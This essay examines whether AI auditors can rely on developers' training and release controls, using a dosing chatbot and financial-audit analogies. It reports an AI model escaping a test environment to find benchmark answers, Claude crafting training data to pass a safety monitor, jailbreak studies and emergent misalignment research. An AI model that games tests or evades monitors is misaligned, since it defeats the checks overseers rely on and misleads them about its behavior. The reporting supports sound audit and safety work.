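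The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Two other research groups had filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the training data, and after safety fine-tuning their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be toxic or comply with harmful requests without any precise knowledge.

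As another control, they added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the models to know less about the real subject. Scores on the stand-in questions often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more attuned to biology, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. A test of whether the control had been applied would not have detected this failure.

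**Safety training after pretraining.** O'Brien and colleagues also tested *circuit breaking*, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. At first it was about as effective as filtering, doing slightly better on multiple-choice tests and slightly worse on cloze tests. Unlike filtering, it also made models worse at using hazardous information in the prompt.

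When the researchers continued training the models on general text unrelated to hazardous biology, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models even resisted 10,000 steps of training on the subject that the filter had removed. For an auditor, this means that a routine update can undo safety training even if it is unrelated to the hazard.

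These models were small and lacked the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot conversational, and the tests covered only one subject. The percentages are not evidence about dosing advice or the much larger models companies now sell.

### Runtime controls

Some runtime controls are ordinary software. If the chatbot has no connection to a pharmacy's ordering system, it can't order a drug, whatever its model has learned. An auditor can inspect the permissions and try a forbidden action, much as a financial auditor tests a program that blocks mismatched payments.

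A filter on the chatbot's answers is often itself a learned model, so the auditor has to measure how many bad answers it lets through and how many good ones it blocks. Gomez and colleagues note that such classifiers have measurable miss rates and that assurance about them weakens as people find new ways around them. If a person has to approve each action, the auditor needs to check whether that person examines the requests or just clicks "approve".

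Logs from the live system help with all of these if they contain enough. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, the developer had deleted the relevant conversations under its standard retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident.

A clean result on a runtime control is evidence about the product, and only while the control is on. If the developer also sells the same model to a hospital without the filter, the result does not apply there. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. But a good runtime control can make a product acceptable even if the model sometimes errs. The chatbot's developer could add software that withholds any answer giving a dose above the formulary's maximum. The software would first have to extract the drug, dose and patient details from free text, and it could make mistakes in doing so.

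### The pre-release evaluation gate

An *evaluation gate* is a developer's rule against releasing a model that fails its evaluations. The gate is a procedural control, but the release decision depends on behavioral tests. It is a *detective* control because the tests find faults after training has produced them, whereas a *preventive* control stops faults from arising.

The release gate stops a bad model only if the tests reveal the fault and managers act on the result. Suppose the tests would reveal 90% of serious dosing faults, but managers hold back the release in only two thirds of those cases. The gate then stops 60% of the faults, the same share as if the tests revealed only 60% and managers always acted. Minutes and sign-offs are evidence of how managers respond, but not of how many faults the tests would reveal, so an auditor who relies on the gate is relying on the developer's own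 testing.

The auditor should first check how well the developer's questions cover the audit criterion. Suppose the developer's 2,000 dosing questions concern only 120 of the 500 drugs in the formulary. A perfect score would be good evidence about those 120 drugs but weak evidence about the other 380. The questions might also leave out patients with kidney disease, or conversations in which the user mentions a second medicine only in the third message. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out what the model can do. Neatly worded questions may miss errors that a panicked parent's message would trigger.

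**Independence.** The auditor also needs to know who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, and whether the people training the model could see either. If the questions leaked into the training data, the model may have learned the answers to them. Gomez and colleagues warn that outsiders may see purely internal assurance as "marking one's own homework". They recommend safeguards such as a cooling-off period for auditors who recently helped design the controls.

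Even reasonable choices can favor the developer. In one comparison, Moonshot gave a score of zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the reference answers online. Maier considers the rule reasonable but points out that it benefited the model of the company applying it. Constantin reports that Moonshot's own Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August 2026, when it escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A final score would not reveal that a model had looked up the answers, so the auditor should read some of the transcripts.

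The auditor should ask for the results of every test run, including the failures. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer then releases a version that passed, the report on it would look the same as if the developer had succeeded on the first attempt.

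**Re-performance.** Re-performing the gate means rerunning the developer's tests on the same model with the same settings. The answers may differ because the program picks tokens partly at random, so the auditor should compare overall scores. If the chatbot originally got 96% of 500 questions right, a rerun at 95% would be unremarkable, but 88% would need an explanation. Pharmacists should also regrade some of the answers, especially if the developer used an automatic grader. A successful rerun confirms that the developer reported its results accurately, but it has the same gaps as the original test because it uses the same questions.

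Auditors may not get the access they need for this. Gomez and colleagues describe METR's external review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR, which evaluates AI models, relied mainly on the company's responses about detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but a financial auditor could not rely on a control if the only evidence for it was the company's answers.

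Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check, in which a program computes a short fingerprint from a model's parameter file. Almost any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the tested and released models have the same fingerprint, their parameters are the same.

The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed by 9.5 percentage points on Moonshot's test, so a result from the wrong one would have been misleading. For a chatbot, the auditor has to compare the standing instructions, filters, connected tools and settings for picking tokens as well as the parameters, because they can all change its answers.

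### The chatbot's controls

The chatbot developer's records cover the first four controls in this table. The fifth is a filter that the developer might add to the live product.

| Control | Class | What the auditor could do | What a clean result would show about doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' approval of the release | Procedural | Read the minutes and check which results the managers saw | Nothing beyond those results |
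| Pharmacists' review of medical training data | Behavior-shaping, with a procedural sign-off | Have another pharmacist repeat the review on a sample | The reviewed data contains few wrong doses |
| Safety training | Behavior-shaping | Compare answers from before and after the training | How far answers improved on the tested questions, for this version |
| Evaluation gate | Procedural, based on behavioral tests | Check coverage, independence and version, and rerun the tests | The approximate error rate on the kinds of question covered |
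| Filter on live answers | Runtime | Feed it known wrong doses and count the misses | How often it withholds such errors from users of this product |

The pharmacists' review looks like the kind of filtering that worked for O'Brien and colleagues, because a dose is a precise fact. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered the entire training set, while the pharmacists reviewed only the medical data. A forum post with the wrong dose of warfarin may still be in the general web text. A user can also paste a wrong dose into the conversation, which no review of training data can remove.

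Even with the correct dose per kilogram, the chatbot might multiply it wrongly or fail to ask what the toddler weighs. Failing to ask is a tendency, so safety training is a more natural remedy than deleting documents. To check whether the training worked, the auditor would need conversations in which the parent leaves out the weight, and the developer's evaluation may not contain any.

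## Does reliance on controls carry over to learned behavior?

Suppose the auditor has tested the chatbot developer's controls and found nothing wrong. The pharmacists reviewed every batch of medical training data, the safety training followed the written policy, and managers released the model only after it passed its evaluations. The argument that the auditor should still ask as many dosing questions as before has three premises and a conclusion:

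1. An auditor may rely on a control only if it would prevent or catch the kind of failure that the substantive test looks for.
2. Most development-process controls act on data, people and documents, not on the model's outputs.
3. Nobody can yet derive a model's behavior from those data, people and documents.
4. Clean results on these controls therefore do not support a low control risk for behavior.

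### Whether the control would catch the failure

Premise 1 comes from financial auditing, where an excellent control can be irrelevant to what the auditor is testing. An auditor has no reason to do less work on the value of a company's unsold stock just because the company matches its invoices well.

Auditors also consider *indirect* controls, which catch no errors themselves but help other controls to work, such as a limit on who may alter the matching program. According to AUASB, the revisions that the IAASB proposed in August 2026 would clarify that an indirect control can fail without changing the auditor's conclusion about the direct ones. At the chatbot's developer, the release committee's charter and the access logs are indirect controls, so they can support a control that catches wrong doses but can't replace one.

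Auditors rely on a company's controls to catch errors in how it records sales, even though the controls don't produce the sales. So the fact that a developer's controls don't produce a model's behavior doesn't by itself rule them out as evidence about that behavior.

A control can work without examining the thing the auditor cares about. Suppose a shop manager checks the price list every morning, and a program multiplies price by quantity for each sale. The manager's check is a control over invoices, even though the manager never sees one, because the program calculates them from the listed prices by a known rule. The pharmacists also check an input, the doses in the training data. But no known rule links a dose in a training document to an answer, so the auditor can't work out from the design of the pharmacists' review what share of wrong answers it prevents.

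### Which controls act on outputs

Premise 2 is true of sign-offs, documentation and data reviews, but some development-process controls act on outputs. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, although further training then changes the model. At the evaluation gate, the developer grades answers from the model it intends to release. The gate can therefore catch wrong doses, and premise 2 is not a reason to dismiss it.

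Relying on the gate can save the auditor a lot of work. But the gate consists of the developer's own behavioral tests, so this doesn't show that governance or data controls can replace running the model.

The auditor also has to judge the gate as a whole, including its questions, its grading and the managers' decision. When two or more controls are needed together to affect a risk, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat them as a single procedure and to count a lapse in any of them. If the graders mark a tenth of the wrong doses as correct, the gate misses those errors even if managers act on every failure reported to them.

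### Deriving behavior and estimating it

Premise 3 is hard to dispute as worded. Even careful researchers have guessed wrong about the effect of training data. For example, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training data, and their models' biology scores often rose.

But the premise is stricter than an audit requires. The invoice auditor estimates what share of the errors the matching would catch, without working out which payments will be wrong. The chatbot's auditor likewise needs a defensible estimate of what share of dosing failures the data review prevents.

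Such an estimate could come from experience instead of theory. If developers had trained fifty pairs of models, one model in each pair with a pharmacists' review and one without, and the review had always removed between 60% and 70% of dosing errors, an auditor could reasonably use that range for the next similar model. Nobody has published such a record for dosing advice, and training large models in pairs would be very expensive. The argument depends on the premise that nobody can yet reliably estimate how much these controls reduce behavioral failures, and better experiments could overturn that premise.

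With premise 3 reworded, the conclusion follows for the controls that don't act on outputs, though it doesn't imply that they are useless. The pharmacists' review may prevent most dosing errors, but the auditor has no estimate of how many, and the PCAOB's rules require auditors to assess control risk at the maximum when evidence is lacking. Inspecting 400 sign-offs instead of 40 would make the auditor more certain about the sign-offs but would provide no more evidence about the doses. The PCAOB points out that doing more of a procedure cannot address a risk unless the evidence it yields is relevant and reliable.

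### Invoice matching and the chatbot's controls

Five conditions make it reasonable for an auditor to rely on invoice matching. The table shows how far they hold for three of the controls that the chatbot's developer has or might add.

| Condition | Invoice matching | Training-data review | Evaluation gate | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control acts on every item | Yes, on every payment | No, it acts on documents and not on answers | Depends on the criterion | Yes, while it is on |
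| People agree on what counts as an error | Yes | Yes, for a stated dose | Yes for doses, less so for judgments such as urgency | Yes, for doses above the maximum |
| The rate of lapses limits the rate of errors | Yes, for errors that matching can reveal | No | Only for questions like those in the evaluation | Yes, if the measured miss rate holds for live answers |
| The same logic applies to every item | Yes if a program does the matching, not if a person does | No, people do the review | No, the model may treat similar questions differently | Only in parts that follow fixed rules |
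| The control and what it acts on stay the same over the period | Yes, if the company controls changes | Until the developer adds data or retrains | Until the model, its settings or its users change | Until the filter or the kind of answer changes |

Suppose an employee skips the matching on 5% of payments, and 20% of those payments are wrong. If the matching catches every error of the relevant kind, all the remaining errors of that kind are in the skipped payments. They affect 5% × 20%, or 1%, of all payments, and could not affect more than 5% even if every skipped payment were wrong. The PCAOB explains that a lapse leads to a misstatement only if the lapse and the misstatement occur on the same transaction, which is why auditors can learn something about errors by counting lapses.

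At the chatbot's developer, lapses in the data review are counted per document, while errors are counted per answer. One forum post that a pharmacist missed might affect thousands of answers about warfarin, or none. The chatbot can also give a wrong dose when the pharmacists missed nothing. A lapse rate of 1%, or even zero, therefore puts no upper limit on the rate of wrong answers.

The output filter is much closer to invoice matching. If 2% of the chatbot's draft answers contain an excessive dose and the filter misses one in ten of those, 0.2% of drafts reach users with an excessive dose.

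The miss rate is the weak point because the auditor measured it on a chosen set of wrong doses. A filter that is itself a learned model may share the chatbot's mistakes. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns of this in systems where several AI agents use one model. People on a team can check each other because they have different perspectives, but a flaw in a shared model can affect all the agents at once. If the chatbot and the filter both learned a wrong dose from the same web pages, the filter will tend to pass that dose when the chatbot gives it. A filter that looks doses up in the formulary would avoid this problem.

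Whether the gate covers every item depends on the criterion. Suppose the criterion is a rate, such as at most one in a thousand answers to users' dosing questions exceeding the maximum dose. The item is then the model, and the developer tests each model before release, so the gate covers every item. A large random sample of real questions would be good evidence of whether a model meets the criterion. If the criterion is that *no* answer may exceed the maximum, every possible conversation is an item, and the gate leaves nearly all of them untested.

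The formulary gives the chatbot's auditor a clearer standard than most AI auditors have. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations, publishes the framework companies most often use to evaluate their financial controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change for generative AI. It expects companies to set tolerances for qualities such as accuracy, bias and data leakage instead of relying on a single pass or fail. An auditor can work with a tolerance, but it can hide where the errors are. For example, a chatbot with a 2% error rate might make all its errors in answers about infants.

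### Whether one test of an AI tool is enough

Accountants have mostly debated this in a related setting, where a company uses generative AI in its own bookkeeping. An auditor may need to test an ordinary invoice-matching program only once for each kind of case, but most of the recent guidance suggests much more testing if a language model does the matching.

COSO calls generative AI "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advises companies to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. It suggests having people redo or sample the work, running the tool on test populations that include unusual cases, comparing several models, and monitoring for changes. In one illustrative case, a legal team used an AI tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so a single test on a clean PDF would have been misleading about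 the faxes. Later, a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours of noticing.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes a shift from point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring. The Tennessee Society of CPAs' *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* describes a shift in the auditor's question, from whether a system functions as designed to whether its outputs are reliable.

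The word "probabilistic" covers two problems here. The first is randomness in how a program picks tokens, which a developer can mostly remove by always picking the most probable one. The second is that nobody wrote a rule that makes the model treat similar cases alike, and removing the randomness doesn't fix this.

KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) contrasts deterministic AI, which follows fixed rules and suits automated controls, with probabilistic AI, whose outputs need more human review. A language model with randomness turned off doesn't fit well in either group. It repeats its answer when given the same question, but a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that it will answer a different one correctly.

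Other accountants are more open to reliance. In an example from the same KPMG handbook, a machine-learning tool learns from past data and user feedback which differences in royalty statements need investigation. KPMG describes an *automated* control over the tool's ability to identify those differences, while a manager reviews how staff resolved the flagged cases. In *AI's transformative role in financial reporting*, KPMG expects companies to move gradually from human review to automated controls as confidence in the models grows. For high-volume work with well-defined rules, Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (2026) already describes a setup in which people step in only when the system crosses a threshold. The audit evidence then consists of records such as exception logs and the system's tuning history.

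The audit firm Linford & Co argues most directly for reliance, saying that auditors can rely on an AI system with clear controls even if they can't see every parameter. But its controls include model testing, and it wants test results that show how the system acts under pressure. Its argument therefore supports relying on well-documented behavioral tests, and gives little support to an auditor who has only data reviews and meeting minutes.

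Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* is stricter. It recommends both kinds of work, but says audit reports should separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as substantive testing, from those that support only limited assurance, such as reviews of controls. Financial auditors don't separate them this way, because their tests of controls contribute to reasonable assurance. Compact doesn't explain why it treats AI audits differently, but the lack of an estimate of what development controls prevent would be a good reason.

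Compact's own example also shows how easily an auditor can test the wrong thing. The auditor of a fictional loan-scoring system reruns old applications to see whether the scores stay the same. Matching scores show that the model is stable, but not that the scores are right. Compact therefore suggests calculating some results by hand with the same business rules. That works for the loan approval threshold, but not for a learned score, which has no written rules to calculate it from.

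KPMG cautions that companies that buy AI from a vendor may have limited ability to rely on the vendor's controls for the reliability of AI-generated results. It considers AI certifications useful for assessing a vendor's governance, but does not consider them to provide assurance over the risks of AI.

### The reply from accounting estimates

A defender of relying on controls might argue that if auditors can give reasonable assurance on a bank's estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay, they should be able to do the same for a chatbot's behavior. The bank produces this estimate with statistical models, economic forecasts and a good deal of judgment, and the actual losses aren't known when the auditor signs the opinion. For some estimates that depend on complex models, auditors have to test controls because direct tests alone may not provide enough evidence.

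This is a good argument against the view that auditors can rely on controls only where there are written rules and a known right answer, but it is a weak reason to run fewer behavioral tests. The PCAOB requires auditors to test controls over these estimates in addition to running direct tests. Its standard on responding to risk also calls for more persuasive evidence about the controls when they provide most of the assurance. If auditors of AI systems copied these rules, they would do more work in total.

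Some financial auditors are looking to strengthen their direct tests of complex estimates. IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that, according to practitioners and others, auditors may struggle to get enough evidence in some cases, such as loan losses at large banks, without technology to help analyze the data.

Direct tests of a loan-loss estimate are weak because the losses lie in the future. The chatbot's advice on the maximum dose of paracetamol can be checked today, because a pharmacist can look up the dose. The chatbot's behavior is more like an estimate when an auditor cannot yet test it, as with advice about a drug that is not on the market.

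The bank's estimate is also just one or a few figures, so the auditor can calculate a separate estimate and, a year later, compare both with the actual losses. Overestimates on some loans can offset underestimates on others. The chatbot's answers go to different people, so a cautious answer to one patient about potassium doesn't offset a dangerous answer to another about warfarin.

Even the looser rule the IAASB has proposed would probably not help the chatbot's developer, because it excludes significant risks and high inherent risks. The risk of giving wrong dosing advice for toddlers would clearly be both.

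### Using the records to choose the questions

An auditor can also use process evidence to decide where to test. Suppose the records show that the pharmacists read all the data on adult doses but only a tenth of the data on children's doses. The auditor could replace half of the planned questions about adult doses with questions about children's doses. To do this, the auditor only needs to know that children's doses are probably the riskier group, not what share of errors the review prevents.

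This is probably the best use of the developer's records, but it redistributes the questions without reducing their number. The PCAOB requires auditors who select particular items to consider whether the remaining items might contain a material error, and to test those too if there is a reasonable possibility that they do. It also wants auditors to make some of their selections unpredictable. Auditors of AI systems have the same reason to keep some questions random, because a developer who knows that auditors follow the records can tidy them. If the records predicted where the errors were over many audits, auditors could begin to justify smaller samples in the groups that look safe.

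### The reply from frozen models

A developer can freeze a model's parameters, and an auditor can check a fingerprint of the file to confirm that they haven't changed. This resembles benchmarking, where auditors rely on an earlier year's test of a program that hasn't changed. The comparison holds for repeating the same test. If a chatbot did well on 2,000 questions in January, and its parameters, instructions, filters and settings are the same in June, the auditor can expect about the same score on those questions and has little reason to ask them again.

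Knowing that the model is frozen helps the auditor much less with questions that nobody has asked. All year, a frozen chatbot might give the right dose when parents state a child's weight in kilograms and the wrong dose when they state it in pounds. Its users can change too. If a hospital starts recommending the chatbot to kidney patients in April, the January questions no longer represent what people ask, even though the developer has changed nothing.

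## Experiments on how far training inputs predict behavior

The argument against relying on development-process controls depends on the premise that nobody can yet reliably estimate how much these controls reduce behavioral failures. Some researchers have tested parts of this premise by running the same training process many times and comparing the resulting models. Others have trained models on data that would pass a check and then measured the models' behavior.

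### Training the same model many times

A number called the *random seed* sets the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. An auditor would see the same data reviews, settings and sign-offs for two training runs that differed only in their seeds.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final component. On standard test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

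The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch a model that compares words and ignores grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On swaps like this, the worst copy scored 0% and the best scored 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can do well on ordinary sentences either by following the grammar or by checking for shared words, so the training data did little to favor either method. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the copies had learned to use grammar, while the rest treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words.

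The copies' scores were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories of sentences. An auditor who knew only the training process could not have predicted which category would be the exception.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in several fields. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but may behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photos and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos was little help in predicting its accuracy on altered photos.

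Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photos from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed in accuracy on particular skin types, although for most skin types the researchers could not rule out sampling noise. The researchers also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed at both stages.

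Noise from a limited number of test questions can make such a spread look wider than it is. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points after removing that noise. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its much wider spread was real.

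### Whether larger models vary as much

BERT is tiny by current standards. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models with a billion parameters, which are larger but still far smaller than the ones companies sell. They used 25 *data recipes*, each a body of pretraining text with its own sources and filtering, and three models pretrained from each recipe with different seeds. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training with different seeds, for a total of 150 models.

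The researchers gave each model 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around safety training, and ran each prompt 20 times. They measured how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, then calculated the correlation of these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked best on both models.

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
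| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

Jailbreaks that worked on one model tended to work on the others, since some jailbreaks are stronger than others. Apart from this general overlap, models that shared a pretraining run were much more alike in which prompts worked on them, while models that shared a data recipe were only slightly more alike.

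The data had more influence on a model's overall failure rate. The recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate, the individual pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%, although the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Choosing and filtering data therefore seems to matter for the failure rate. But a single model's rate was an unreliable guide to its recipe, because its standard error of 3.4 percentage points was almost as large as the standard deviation of the recipes' averages, 3.5 points.

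The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data and order of examples. After safety training, the repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds. Graphics processors do not always perform calculations in the same way, and small differences can grow over a long training run. An auditor who repeats a pretraining run may therefore get a model that fails on different prompts, whereas repeating an invoice match should give the same result.

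An automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal, but it missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to about 28%. They found the same pattern when they labeled a sample of answers from four of the models by hand, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain the pattern.

Evidence is mixed on whether the spread shrinks in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of the pretraining run was only slightly smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million or 300 million.

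The average also hides some runs that go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) notes that two of the nine new runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in loss and became outliers. A developer would notice such a spike in the training log, so process evidence would help an auditor here.

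None of these experiments repeated the pretraining of a model as large as the leading commercial ones, so it is unknown whether leading models vary as much as the small ones. Cost is a major obstacle to such experiments. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of seven-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The differences in the experiments above came from chance, but researchers have also been surprised by what models learn from a dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure computer code. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), this could lead the models to give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

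*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict that training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly in general. The paper's explanation is that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for the model to learn than behaving badly only on that task.

A careful reviewer might reject the insecure code as bad code, but other training data gives reviewers less reason to object. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer requests for a bird's name with names that had gone out of use since 1838. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Every answer in the training data was a real historical bird name, so a fact-checker might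 have objected only that the names were old.

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on an internet forum, one with the answers users rated highest and one with those they rated lowest. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on these datasets. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, but the low-rated answers caused more.

That result calls for some caution because emergent misalignment is hard to measure. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed misaligned under the usual evaluation after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that the evaluation counted several types of response that did not fit the definition of emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues reused much of the original evaluation, so their figures may have the same problem. The original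 researchers also warn, in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, that the size of the effect varies between seeds and can change a lot when the test questions are altered slightly. They recommend training at least a couple of models for every setup.

### Data that passes its checks

Even very strict screening of training data can let a trait through, as Cloud and colleagues showed in another 2025 experiment. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and more selectively in a small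 open-weight model, but only when the teacher and the student started from the same parameters.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In small open-weight models, it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA that takes less computation, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. After one student model learned from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals when the instructions were the same as in training. With other instructions, it mentioned them in 13% to 20% of answers, compared with 9% before training.

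Clarke and colleagues did get a related effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model, though in most runs it disappeared as training continued. So trait transmission is probably not a common cause of failures in finished products. Auditors should still consider the instructions, because a behavioral test that uses different instructions from the live product could miss a trait that users would see.

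Two experiments from late 2026 targeted data checks more directly. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. An auditor who tested whether the monitor had screened every document would have found the control operating as designed.

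The experiment deliberately favored the attacker by letting Claude practice against the monitor, which is only one of several defenses at Anthropic. The researchers never deployed the resulting models. The result shows that harmful data can pass such a check, but it doesn't show how often ordinary data does.

Clarke and colleagues found that a nearly harmless dataset can become harmful when mixed with clean data. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model on examples with a hidden flaw, and its rate of misaligned answers under one kind of prompt rose from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they mixed in similar clean examples, the rate reached 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4%, so a routine evaluation would probably have missed the change. They explain this as an effect of contrast with the clean examples, which teaches the model to connect the bad behavior with the first kind of prompt.

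The researchers created the flawed data themselves, used two small language models, and did not test pretraining. But the result is a problem for any review that approves data one batch at a time, like the pharmacists' review at the chatbot's developer. The pharmacists can check a batch for wrong doses, but they can't tell from that batch alone what the model will learn once the developer combines it with the rest of the training data.

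### What training inputs do predict

Some properties of a model are quite predictable. Developers routinely forecast a large model's pretraining loss (the average of the penalty −ln p over many tokens) by training smaller models and extending the trend in their losses. The forecast depends mainly on the amount of computing power and data.

An average like this can hide a dangerous error. Suppose one token in a million states a child's dose, and a flaw in the data lowers the model's probability for the right token from 0.9 to 0.1. The penalty on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 2.3, but the average loss rises by only about 0.000002.

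Average scores on standard tests are fairly stable too, as with the 100 copies of BERT. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a change to the training of a three-billion-parameter model, using three seeds. In each category of practical task, the change moved the average score in the same direction with all three seeds. On a grammar test, however, it lowered the score with one seed and raised it with another.

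*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides the best evidence against the premise. In it, Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict misalignment before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would noticeably worsen a given failure, based on the data and some facts about the model.

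Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them to forecast whether training on a dataset would make a particular failure worse. The researchers' own system did better. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it would encourage bad behavior. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model being trained was to it before training. Given one case in which the failure got worse and one in which it didn't, the system assigned the higher probability to the right case 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 65% for the leading AI models and 50% for guessing.

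This was a demanding test because the researchers had fitted the formula to weaker models and other datasets. The forecasts were also *well calibrated*, meaning that when the system gave a failure a 30% chance of getting worse, it got worse about 30% of the time. An auditor needs calibration to turn a forecast into an estimate of control risk.

The system is still far from accurate enough to replace testing. It was wrong about three times in ten on a set with equal numbers of both outcomes. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. Using the forecasts to remove suspect training examples improved the models' multiple-choice results, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear. They also studied only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, whereas a commercial model learns from far more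 data in several stages.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal responses to questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer harmfully afterward. These responses explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions.

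All these results depend on earlier behavioral tests. Chen and colleagues could fit their formula only because they had trained a dozen weaker models and measured how each behaved. An auditor would need a similar record of past experience to estimate what the pharmacists' review prevents.

| Claim about behavior | How well training inputs predict it |
|---|---|
| Average loss on general text | Well |
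| Average score on questions like those in training | Well; McCoy and colleagues found a range of 1.2 points over 100 copies |
| Whether new fine-tuning data will worsen a known kind of failure | Better than chance, but with many errors |
| How often a model gives in to jailbreaks | Partly; the data explained about half of the variation for Chang and colleagues |
| Which jailbreaks work on a particular model | Partly, because some work on most models, but the choice of data adds little |
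| Accuracy on an unusual kind of question | Sometimes very poorly, with scores from 0% to 66% in one case |
| A kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure | No demonstrated method; experts failed to predict emergent misalignment |

The health chatbot's criterion, that no answer gives more than the maximum dose, falls mostly in the lower half of the table. It concerns individual answers, including those to unusual questions, rather than an average.

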